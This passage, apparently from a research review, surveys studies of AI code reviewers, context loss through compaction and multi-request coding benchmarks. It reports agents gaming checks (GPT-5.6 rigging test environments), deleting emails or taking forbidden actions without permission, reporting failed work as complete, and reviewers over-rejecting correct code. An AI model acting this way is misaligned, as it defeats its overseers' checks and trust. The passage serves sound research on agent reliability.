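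Guo and colleagues reran 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' environments, but this produced no additional verdicts. Repairing the software that runs the tests raised the number of design traces with a verdict from 13 to 16 out of 32. They also worried that Gemini might write tests that favoured the patch it had seen, but they found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the reference. Tests written without seeing the patch were worse. The main difficulty was writing a test that checked for exactly what the issue required.

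### Rejecting correct code

Reviewers can also reject good code for breaking requirements that nobody stated. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. The models had to decide from the description and the code alone whether the program met the requirement. They had to answer only yes or no under one prompt, add an explanation under another, and add both an explanation and a corrected program under the longest.

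The longer prompts often made reviewers stricter. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix what it rejected. It also accepted fewer faulty programs, but it had accepted few when giving only a verdict. Jin and Chen call this tendency to find fault with correct code "over-correction".

They sorted 4,190 explanations for mistaken rejections by the main complaint. Nearly half alleged a mistake in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the description, 13% claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" instead of "at most", and 12% misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. In 61 cases GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, and in 93% of those it rejected code that its explanation described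 as correct.

The problem is much smaller with newer models and better labels. Farrag gave the same programs to six models from late 2026. Under the original scoring, they rejected 15% of the correct programs with the short prompt and 20% with the longest, compared with averages of 42% and 61% for Jin and Chen's models. On his corrected labels, the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. The longer prompt still leads to more wrong rejections, but it also produces explanations that the coding agent can use. According to model judges, 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted fault.

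Jin and Chen also proposed a filter that runs the reviewer's corrected program next to the original. If both pass the tests and give the same outputs on extra inputs, the correction was unnecessary, so the filter overturns the rejection. It also overturns the rejection if the original passes and the correction fails. The filter cut average over-rejection from 55% to 16% on one benchmark and from 51% to 24% on another. However, it used the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer wouldn't normally have.

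Farrag therefore reran it with only the examples in the task descriptions. Over-rejection fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, the same as with the hidden tests. Most of the benefit came from comparing the two programs on generated inputs, which a wrapper could also do. The comparison also exposed errors in the benchmark. In 57 of the 82 cases where a correction and a supposedly correct program gave different outputs, the description supported the correction.

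### Reviewers that gather their own evidence

Farrag's reviewers accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs, but those were short functions with planted bugs. A reviewer of a real patch has to find the relevant code in a large project and decide what to test. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could interact with an environment consistently outperformed judges that only read, though its 155 tasks didn't involve reviewing patches.

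Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tools to read files, search the project and run code. On 40 core traces, it abstained nearly half the time, and 36% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 46% for the cascade on the same traces. GPT-4.1 also used 58 to 84 times as many input tokens as the cascade, though this comparison leaves out the cascade's generated tests. GPT-4.1 ran fewer than one command per trace on average, so this was far from a full trial of a reviewer with tools.

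Shen and colleagues ran a stronger experiment in November 2026. Three current Claude models, working in Claude Code, could explore the Django repository and write and run their own tests. Each model reviewed 90 patches at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Faulty patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Good patches rejected | Average cost per review |
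| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% | $0.044 / $0.095 / $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% | $0.023 / $0.027 / $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% | $0.002 / $0.004 / $0.008 |

These reviewers leave good patches alone far more often than Guo and colleagues' cascade, though the two studies used different patches. More effort helped all three models, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the faulty patches. At low effort, Opus ran no tests from the command line in 23 of its 90 reviews. Haiku at high effort accepted slightly more faulty patches than Opus at medium effort, at about a twelfth of the cost, but with 90 patches the true difference could be large in either direction.

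In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a faulty patch, the reviewer's comments described the defect that the stricter tests had found. Models classified the comments, and no human checked the results. The reviewer may have decided that the issue didn't require the behaviour those tests checked, which would often be reasonable given how strict some of them were. Still, a wrapper that reads only the verdict would discard these comments, so it makes sense to pass them to the developer even when the reviewer accepts the patch.

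Knowing the official fix didn't seem to help Opus judge patches. Given only the issue text, it could reproduce about two thirds of the fix lines that didn't appear in the issue, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the faulty patches for issues whose fix it could recall completely, and 27% where it recalled only part. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, or the issues it recalled completely may have been harder to review.

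*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found a similar gap between looking at the right code and finding the fault. Its review agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, reported something about it in 80.2%, and found the bug in 56.2%. They spent most of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running code. On one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Removing the agent's closing summary wouldn't have prevented this, because the comment was part of the patch.

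Even a reviewer that runs code may not test the submission. Farrag had Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 short programs with permission to run Python. It caught every faulty program but rejected 18% of the correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the submitted program unchanged only once. Running the correction doesn't show whether the original was wrong. A wrapper can avoid this by running the reviewer's test on the submitted patch itself and refusing any rejection that the test doesn't support.

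## Evidence on lost task context and reviews meant to restore it

A reviewer can test a patch only against the requirements it has. In the experiments above, the task was one short text that every reviewer had. In a long session, the requirements come in many messages over several hours, and the agent, the reviewer or both may be missing some.

Compaction may remove a requirement, the model may overlook it in a long prompt, or a new session or subagent may never receive it. The agent may also drift towards a more immediate goal, such as making one test pass, even though the requirement is still available.

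### What summaries leave out

Most agents compact a conversation by having a model summarise it. *Wait...what was I doing?* describes such a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. Some agents instead use a fixed rule to keep or drop messages based on their type and position. Either method can discard an instruction that does not matter until hours later.

*TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in only 9.7% of coding sessions (18.4% with Codex and 4.5% with Claude), but the affected sessions averaged 3.7 compactions. *Context Compaction Theory* notes that Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

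Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured which instructions remain after an agent's context is summarized. Their agents had to rebuild command-line programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries tend to omit it too, because the model writes each new summary from the previous one.

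The researchers also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second model judge. It dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the date parser example, the summary would probably keep the request for a parser but could easily lose the ban on changing the interface. Salle and colleagues think the summarising model keeps what is needed to continue the task. An agent can also recover much of what it is building from its own files, but those files don't record a ban.

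Ordinary benchmark scores barely show this loss. Forcing Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to compact their context earlier did not measurably change their scores. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did clearly worse, with its score falling from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses than Salle and colleagues did. They took 126 constraints from GitHub issues and the long traces of the coding agents that had worked on them. No compaction method they tried kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Most of their summarising models were smaller, and they didn't count the main features as constraints, which probably explains much of the difference. When they inserted constraints into other long conversations, an average of 17% survived. Labelling a constraint as important helped,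 but not enough. With one summariser, it raised the survival rate from 9% to 22%.

The researchers also tested whether losing a constraint changes what an agent does. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that losing the instruction caused many of the deletions, and that restoring it doesn't prevent all of them.

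*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a failure after compaction may have another cause. In Salle and colleagues' runs, agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction, when all three rules were still in the prompt.

### Long prompts and long sessions

Agents also break rules that are still in their context. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions in which a project file usually told the agent to begin every function with a particular comment. Without the file, no agent wrote the comment. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in roughly two thirds of functions. The length of the file (25 to 500 lines) and the position of the rule in it made no detectable difference.

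Compliance fell as the session went on, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, a probability of 80% would fall to about 63% after 15 functions. The sessions were short, with a median of 14 turns, so compaction is an unlikely explanation. The decline wasn't steady, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test.

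*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies longer exchanges. Its 100 programming tasks average seven user messages, each with about 13 constraints to check, such as file names and the order of work. The table shows four of the eleven models, all running in Claude Code.

| Model | Constraints met, turns 1–2 | Constraints met, turns 9–10 | All constraints met, turns 1–2 | All constraints met, turns 9–10 |
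| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

Only the longest tasks have a ninth turn, and the code is more complicated by then, so length may not explain the whole decline. Stronger models lost less. All four models are older than the best models of late 2026.

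It isn't clear whether agents get worse because the prompt is longer or because they have taken more steps. *CORVUS* (2026) cites experiments in which longer inputs lowered performance even when the model could retrieve the relevant facts perfectly. But in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested decision tasks instead of coding, success fell as the number of steps grew, and padding the prompt with extra text didn't make it fall significantly faster, while compressing the context did. If this holds for coding, compressing the context more often would be a poor remedy.

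Another possible cause is that users reveal a task bit by bit. To test this, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split a complete instruction into parts. The first message gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail. The model ends up with the same information as if it had received everything at once, which separates the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the task.

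Real users also change their minds. Wen and colleagues found that agents followed a new constraint more reliably than one that replaced an earlier constraint, perhaps because the old constraint was still in the conversation. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) similarly concludes from its own multi-turn tasks that a longer context window helps only if the model can tell which requirements still apply.

### Decisions that never arrive

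A coding agent in a new session won't know about an earlier decision unless it receives a record of it. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a repository with two login modules that had the same function. The team had approved only one of them, and nothing in the code showed which. When asked which module to import, agents in a new session called it "a genuine tie" and chose the wrong one in every trial. When given a note of the decision, they always chose correctly. A frontier model and the much smaller Claude Haiku had identical results, which is unsurprising because neither could infer the decision from the code. The experiment was small, with five repetitions.

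A decision may no longer be treated as binding after it is passed on in a summary. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents handed over workflow rules that blocked certain actions. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of these rules no longer worked as blocks, and agents took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Often the text still mentioned the rule but made it optional, for example by turning a missing authorisation into a check that the next agent could choose to make. When the agents received the original rules directly, they took no forbidden actions. The experiment wasn't specific to coding, but a coding agent makes the same kind of handoff when it describes a task to a subagent.

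The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a way to avoid losing context in Claude Code by using a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. A fork therefore keeps both the earlier decisions and the earlier mistakes.

### Drift towards a nearer goal

An agent can have the right instruction and still end up working on something else. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug report about a web browser that crashed on settings of the wrong type. The report mentioned "iterating over settings values". Claude Code, running Haiku 4.5, addressed this symptom instead of the underlying problem. It wrote tests for the seven helper functions that iterated over the values but missed an eighth, which didn't iterate over them but crashed on the same bad settings.

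The experiments on drift mostly use stronger pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents had to follow a rule that put one value above another, such as efficiency above security. They were much more likely to break a rule that conflicted with security or privacy than one that favoured either. Accumulated context, the agent's values and deliberate pressure all seemed to increase drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) links drift over more than 100,000 tokens to a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context. Neither study directly measures how often an agent neglects a request to get one test to pass.

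Drift can also spread through the conversation history. In a stock-trading simulation described in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents stuck to their goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when they took over the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents can also build on earlier mistakes across separate requests. The risk of inheriting drift is a reason not to give a reviewer the whole conversation.

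### Keeping requirements outside the conversation

The most direct remedy for a lossy summary is to store the requirements outside it. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and copy any constraint into a list. The wrapper added this list to the summary after compaction. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, whereas the summaries alone kept 1% to 12%. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The researchers didn't try the list on the 126 constraints from GitHub issues.

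A simpler method is to put the user's own messages back after each compaction, as the coding agent Mistral Vibe does, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). This can't misstate a rule, but it takes up more of the context window, and the agent has to work out which messages are out of date.

Teams can also write a specification file and treat it as the authority on what to build, instead of the conversation. Wen and colleagues' results give some support for this, because compliance with rules in a repository file declined much less over a session than compliance with rules from user messages. But the agents in McMillan's study did not follow a very simple rule in about a third of functions, even though they had loaded the file containing it. Teams therefore still need a separate check that the agent followed the rules.

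### Checking the patch against the requirements

Liu and colleagues built such a check into a system called DeskCheck. It lists the requirements in the issue, then compares the finished patch with each one by reasoning through what the code would do, without running it. One task from the email service Proton Mail had eight requirements. An ordinary agent edited 15 of the 23 places that needed changes, while DeskCheck worked through its whole list of requirements and solved the task.

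On 731 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeskCheck improved the share of solved tasks by 6.3% to 10.5% compared with two ordinary agents, for an average of $0.14 extra per task. The improvement can't be attributed to the requirement check alone, because DeskCheck also changes how the agent finds the bug, refines the patch and writes tests. Each task also starts with one complete issue. The results suggest that a checklist may help when an agent overlooks part of a long request, but they don't show whether it helps when an instruction has disappeared from the session.

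A wrapper can make the writing agent do a similar check. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a hook responds to each submission with an instruction to assume the patch is wrong. The agent has to restate the issue and derive the correct result from it before looking at what the patch produces. The hook can repeat this up to three times. This order makes sense because an agent that starts from its own code may describe what the code does as the requirement. The agent still needs the original issue for this, not a compacted version.

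Checkpoint reviews apply the same comparison after each subtask, while a developer can still remember why a rule exists. *RepoMAS* (2026) uses tasks that reveal requirements gradually, with a validator that accepts or returns each proposed change. It measures how often an accepted change breaks a requirement that was met before. This measure is useful for checkpoint reviews and close to the right test, although a validator that protects known requirements may not recover forgotten ones.

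No controlled study appears to have tested whether a reviewer catches errors caused by lost context. Studies of summaries measure the loss without a reviewer, and studies of reviewers mostly use tasks too short for context to be lost. A direct test would give a reviewer the original messages from sessions in which compaction had removed a rule, then count the rule violations it caught and the good patches it rejected.

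Practitioners' reports are more enthusiastic but anecdotal. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a project in which an agent wrote a specification, refined it 14 times and then checked the code against it 17 times. These 31 passes fixed 201 defects before a person ran the program. Nobody built the same program without the specification, so it isn't clear how many of those defects ordinary testing would have found, or how many the process had introduced. Practitioners also commonly advise caution once the context window is 40% full, but *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) calls this a rule of thumb, not a proven threshold.

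### Same session or fresh session

The evidence is better on whether the reviewer should work in the session that wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate the patches' correctness from 0 to 10. The models gave some ratings in the same conversation and others in a new conversation, where the patch was presented as part of the user's message.

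The ratings separated good patches from bad ones better in a new conversation. A randomly chosen passing patch was rated above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when the rating was a follow-up question, and 89% when the model gave it in the same reply as the patch. Outside a new conversation, the model mainly became too generous to incorrect patches. In a test with insecure code, one setting made approval five times as likely. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch didn't cause the same leniency, so the patch's position in the conversation seems to matter more than the claim of authorship.

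The 99% figure isn't typical, since Li's much newer judges accepted many failed SWE-bench patches. But Khullar and colleagues compared different presentations of the same work, which makes their result good evidence for using a fresh session.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit. It used 30 short pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviewer models from other companies. The table gives their F1 scores.

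| Reviewer | What it saw | All material | Code only |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Opus 4.6, same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Opus 4.6, same session, second review | The conversation and its first review | 21.7% | 31.9% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | The request and the work | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Opus 4.6, fresh session | The work only | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | The request and the work | 32.3% | 37.2% |
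| GPT-5.4 | The work only | 32.1% | 29.8% |

Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the same session. It also did better than a single same-session review, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Song originally reported a significant advantage, but he later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, and he couldn't confirm that they were real model output.

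The experiment may also underestimate the value of a fresh session because separate sessions inserted the errors, so the writing session had never produced arguments for them. The scoring program is also a weakness because it matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, and two thirds of the fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English.

GPT-5.4 wasn't significantly better than a fresh session of Opus, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review by each found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Opus reviews found 64. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than self-review. On this evidence, a team that can run only one review has little reason to insist on another company's model for reviewing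 code.

Including the original request didn't improve the overall scores much. GPT-5.4 did equally well without it, and the two weaker outside models did slightly better without it, though Song didn't test those differences for significance. A reviewer may still need the request, because a careful reader could notice many of the factual errors, contradictions and missing functions Song planted from the work alone, unlike the date parser's forbidden interface change.

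### What a fresh reviewer doesn't know

A fresh reviewer starts without the writer's assumptions, but also without the good decisions made during the task. Suppose that in the second hour the date-parser developer told the agent to leave out dates with month names in foreign languages. Even a reviewer with every user message would reject a correct patch unless it treated this instruction as overriding the original request. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this is difficult for models.

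Other decisions don't appear in any user message. An agent might try a fast date library, find that it crashes on the company's servers and choose a slower one. A reviewer that doesn't know about the crash may recommend the fast library, and an agent that has forgotten the crash may agree. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) point out that the trace contains such abandoned attempts but the diff doesn't. They propose giving reviewers a short extract of the trace, with each item linked to the step it came from. They haven't yet tested this with human or AI reviewers.

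An extract also brings back some of the agent's reasoning, which could make the reviewer too lenient again. As a compromise, the reviewer could read the user's messages and the patch, then write down its objections before reading the record of decisions. It could withdraw an objection if the record points to a user's message or a command's output, but not if the record contains only the agent's opinion. Nobody seems to have compared this order with others, or measured how often fresh reviewers reject legitimate decisions.

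Sometimes no record of a decision exists. If the team in the login experiment had never written down which module it had approved, a fresh reviewer would have no more information than the fresh coding agent had. The reviewer should then return UNCERTAIN, so that the developer can decide which module to use and add the decision to the specification.

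## Experiments on long chains of requests

A fault that gets past review can also damage later work. If the bank-statement developer next asks for transactions sorted by date, the new code will fail on every date that the hard-coded parser can't read. In November 2026, Cuadron and Gupta measured this kind of damage with BOBA-Bench, in which an agent handles 20 requests in a row on the same project and gets no feedback on whether its earlier work was correct.

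### How the chains work

BOBA-Bench has 280 chains, which come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The researchers looked for changes that developers had made to both the code and its tests, and kept those whose new tests failed before the change and passed after it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a specification for each request from the tests, without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then checked that the specification covered everything the tests needed.

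The agent receives each specification in a fresh conversation, with the project as it stood after the previous request. It can run code and write tests, and it submits the work when it considers the request done. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, and the agent receives the next request regardless of the result. The agent doesn't know it is working on a chain, so it can learn about earlier requests only from the code and the project's history.

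While building the benchmark, the researchers had GPT-5.6 repair broken test environments, and they accepted a repaired environment if its tests gave the expected results. An audit later found that GPT-5.6 had rigged some environments to satisfy this check. Some reported a passing test as failing, so that a request appeared to need work. The researchers dropped all 32 suspicious environments and moved the grading to a separate container. A wrapper that runs its checks inside a container the agent can modify has the same weakness.

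### Half of the chains completed

Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, with eight attempts at each chain. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Requests completed within chains | Chains completed | Chains completed with no mistake on the way |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% |
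| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% |

A chain counts as complete if the final project passes all the hidden tests. An agent can therefore break something at request 5 and still succeed if it repairs the damage by request 20. Only about 40% of attempts had no mistake at any point.

Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with a 95% success rate on single requests, but the 95% applies to requests that start from verified code. Within chains, the models completed 66% to 84% of requests. These rates are lower partly because a request counts as incomplete while a mistake from an earlier request remains in the project.

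The contrast between 95% and 51% is also weak evidence that mistakes harm later work. An agent that failed 5% of requests at random would complete 20 of them without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), which is close to the 40% that the researchers observed. Most of the drop is therefore expected when an agent must succeed 20 times in a row. The researchers needed controlled comparisons to show that one mistake makes the next more likely.

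Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault, according to two model judges. One judge read all 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts, and the other reran 1,733 that were doubtful or unexplained. They concluded that in 795 cases, about one in six, a hidden test was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. No person has checked these labels or the specifications. But another model or another attempt had passed nearly all of the failed requests from a correct starting point, so few of them were impossible.

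### Authorship and verification

An agent in the middle of a chain works on code that it wrote and that nobody has checked, and either fact could explain a failure. *EvoCode-Bench* and other earlier benchmarks didn't fully separate the two. For example, *ChainSWE* (2026) found that agents fixed far fewer bugs when they worked on their own earlier fixes than when they had the correct ones, but an agent's own fixes include both good and bad code, so either explanation remains possible.

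Cuadron and Gupta first tested whether it matters who wrote the existing code. They gave a model the same request on two versions of a project, both of which had passed every earlier test. The developers had written the earlier changes in one version, and the model had written them in the other, retrying each change until it passed. Across eleven models, the success rate on the model's own code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower than on the developers' code to 0.8 points higher, with an average difference of about one point. This suggests that agent code that has passed its tests is nearly as good to build on as human code, at least for the next request.

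The real gap may be slightly larger, because the researchers removed 14 chains in which a model failed a hidden test when building on its own code but passed it when building on the developers' code. They had good reason to remove them, since those tests relied on details of the developers' code that no specification mentioned. But this also excluded cases in which the model's own code was worse to build on.

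The researchers then tested verification by letting models continue after a mistake that nobody had pointed out. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old mistake couldn't count twice. On average, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often than it did after verified work. Part of that gap exists because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, so for three models they also ran the same requests starting from the developers' correct code.

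| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures after an unnoticed mistake | Difference (95% interval) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 points (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 points (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 points (12.4 to 27.2) |

Averaged over the three models, an unnoticed mistake roughly doubles the chance that the next request fails. This is the best evidence so far that mistakes spread, although the result for Fable 5 could be due to chance. It isn't clear how they spread, but new code that relies directly on the fault can't be the whole explanation, because the increase in the failure rate was about as large when the next request didn't touch the code of the failed one (14 to 26 points, with wide margins of error).

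Mistakes also tend to persist. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. Starting a fresh conversation on the faulty project didn't help, and for Fable 5 it made the next failure slightly more likely. Starting fresh removes the writer's assumptions from the conversation but leaves their effects in the code.

### Breaking earlier work

In 44% of cases, the agent's first mistake in a chain broke at least one test that had passed before, usually one from an earlier request in the same chain.

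One chain used Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels put above a function to change what it does. Two of them had to register a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 asked for the decorators to work together and didn't mention using one alone.

In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked for existing behaviour to preserve. It found that the latest commit had just added the decorators and concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them, ran 41 passing tests and submitted the work. The decorators no longer registered anything when used alone, and they stayed that way for the rest of the chain. Across all models, half of the 24 graded attempts at this request passed.

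The agent had looked in the right place, but request 8 wasn't there. A reviewer that received only request 9 would probably have accepted the patch for the same reason. If the wrapper had saved the earlier requests, or tests for them, it could have caught the fault.

Agents' own tests did little to prevent faulty submissions. Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

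### Longer steps and unbroken sessions

Two other benchmarks from late 2026 suggest that the problem isn't specific to small Python projects or fresh conversations. *Multi-Step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks in nine programming languages. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, each with a time limit of two to four hours. One task is to write a Lua interpreter and then update it for each of four later versions of the language. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. Thirty-eight of the tasks were never solved by any model.

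A step passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% after a failed one. This gap is much larger than BOBA-Bench's, but it doesn't measure how much a mistake harms later steps. Most of the graders retest earlier behaviour, so an unrepaired fault can fail the next step by itself. Hard tasks and weak models also produce failures in a row. Zeng and colleagues didn't run the same steps from correct code for comparison, and they list this as future work.

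Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, kept each agent in a single session while it extended one feature through 2 to 10 stages. Agents passed a stage's new tests 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task gave rates of 72.6% and 29.0%, so task difficulty explains little of the gap. Differences in ability between agents may explain more, because weaker agents fail more often at both stages.

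After a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. It noticed the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of those. Detection seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair, although the errors that agents notice may be the ones that are easy to repair.

Compaction mattered much less than earlier errors. Among stages of similar length, those with and without compaction differed by only 5 to 6 points. Agents also rarely broke features that had worked. Of the runs that passed the new tests at every stage, only 7.3% failed the tests of the whole feature at the end. BOBA-Bench's agents broke working features much more often, perhaps because they couldn't remember the earlier requests, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

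Both studies also found that agents rely on weak evidence about their own work. In 52% of the failed steps in Multi-Step SWE, the agent reported the step as complete without mentioning any gaps. One agent building a mail server reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, even though the official standard was in its workspace. Successful agents more often checked their work against an independent source, such as a public test suite.

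Agents also dismissed failing tests. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or predated them. It had confirmed this in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the test on the original code. A wrapper could run this check automatically, without another model.

### Reviewing finished implementations

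Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second model could catch what the first one missed. They took 1,090 wrong implementations from the chains, 109 from each of the ten models, and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, from another attempt. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written them.

Besides seeing the diff, each of these reviewers could write and run tests in a fresh container, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes for running tools. It could accept, reject or abstain. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's tests ran and exercised the code.

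| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Youden's J | Pairs with both verdicts right |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.15 | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 0.04 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 0.03 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.04 | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.01 | 9% |

Seven of the ten reviewers were lenient, and the three strict ones were all GPT models. (Cuadron and Gupta count an undecided review as neither an acceptance nor a rejection, so abstaining lowers a reviewer's J.)

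The results for pairs suggest that GPT-6 Astra, one of the strict reviewers, treated some requests as suspicious whatever the code looked like, perhaps because it read their specifications too strictly. It judged only 9% of the pairs correctly, because it usually gave both versions the same verdict. If it had rejected code at random at the same rate, it would have judged about a quarter of them correctly.

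Running code didn't help much because the reviewers often tested for the wrong thing. Even Opus 5.5's tests rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, and the developers' correct code passed all of a model's tests only 30% to 56% of the time. Vague specifications may be part of the reason, since they allow more than one reasonable test.

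The review task was also unusually hard. The coding agents had submitted every wrong implementation as complete, mostly after running tests, so the easy faults were already gone. Some implementations were wrong only because they broke an earlier request, which a reviewer can't detect if it has only the current one. These difficulties may partly explain why Opus 5.5 accepted more faulty code here than in the Django experiment by Shen and colleagues, though it rejected good patches at a similar rate in both. The results are still a serious warning about letting one agent approve another's work in a long unattended project.

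The experiments also support using a reviewer from a different model. The GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far less of their own correct code. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models'. The reviewers didn't know which model had written the code, so when it was their own, they probably shared that model's reading of the request. A different model is less likely to repeat the same misreading, though it won't necessarily distinguish good code from bad.

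### A correct verdict from outside

Cuadron and Gupta next tested what an agent could do with a verdict that was always right. After each of the first 19 requests, if any hidden test for the requests so far failed, they opened a fresh conversation, gave the agent the latest specification again, and told it that outside verification had failed, without giving any details. The agent then had one round to repair its work before the next request.

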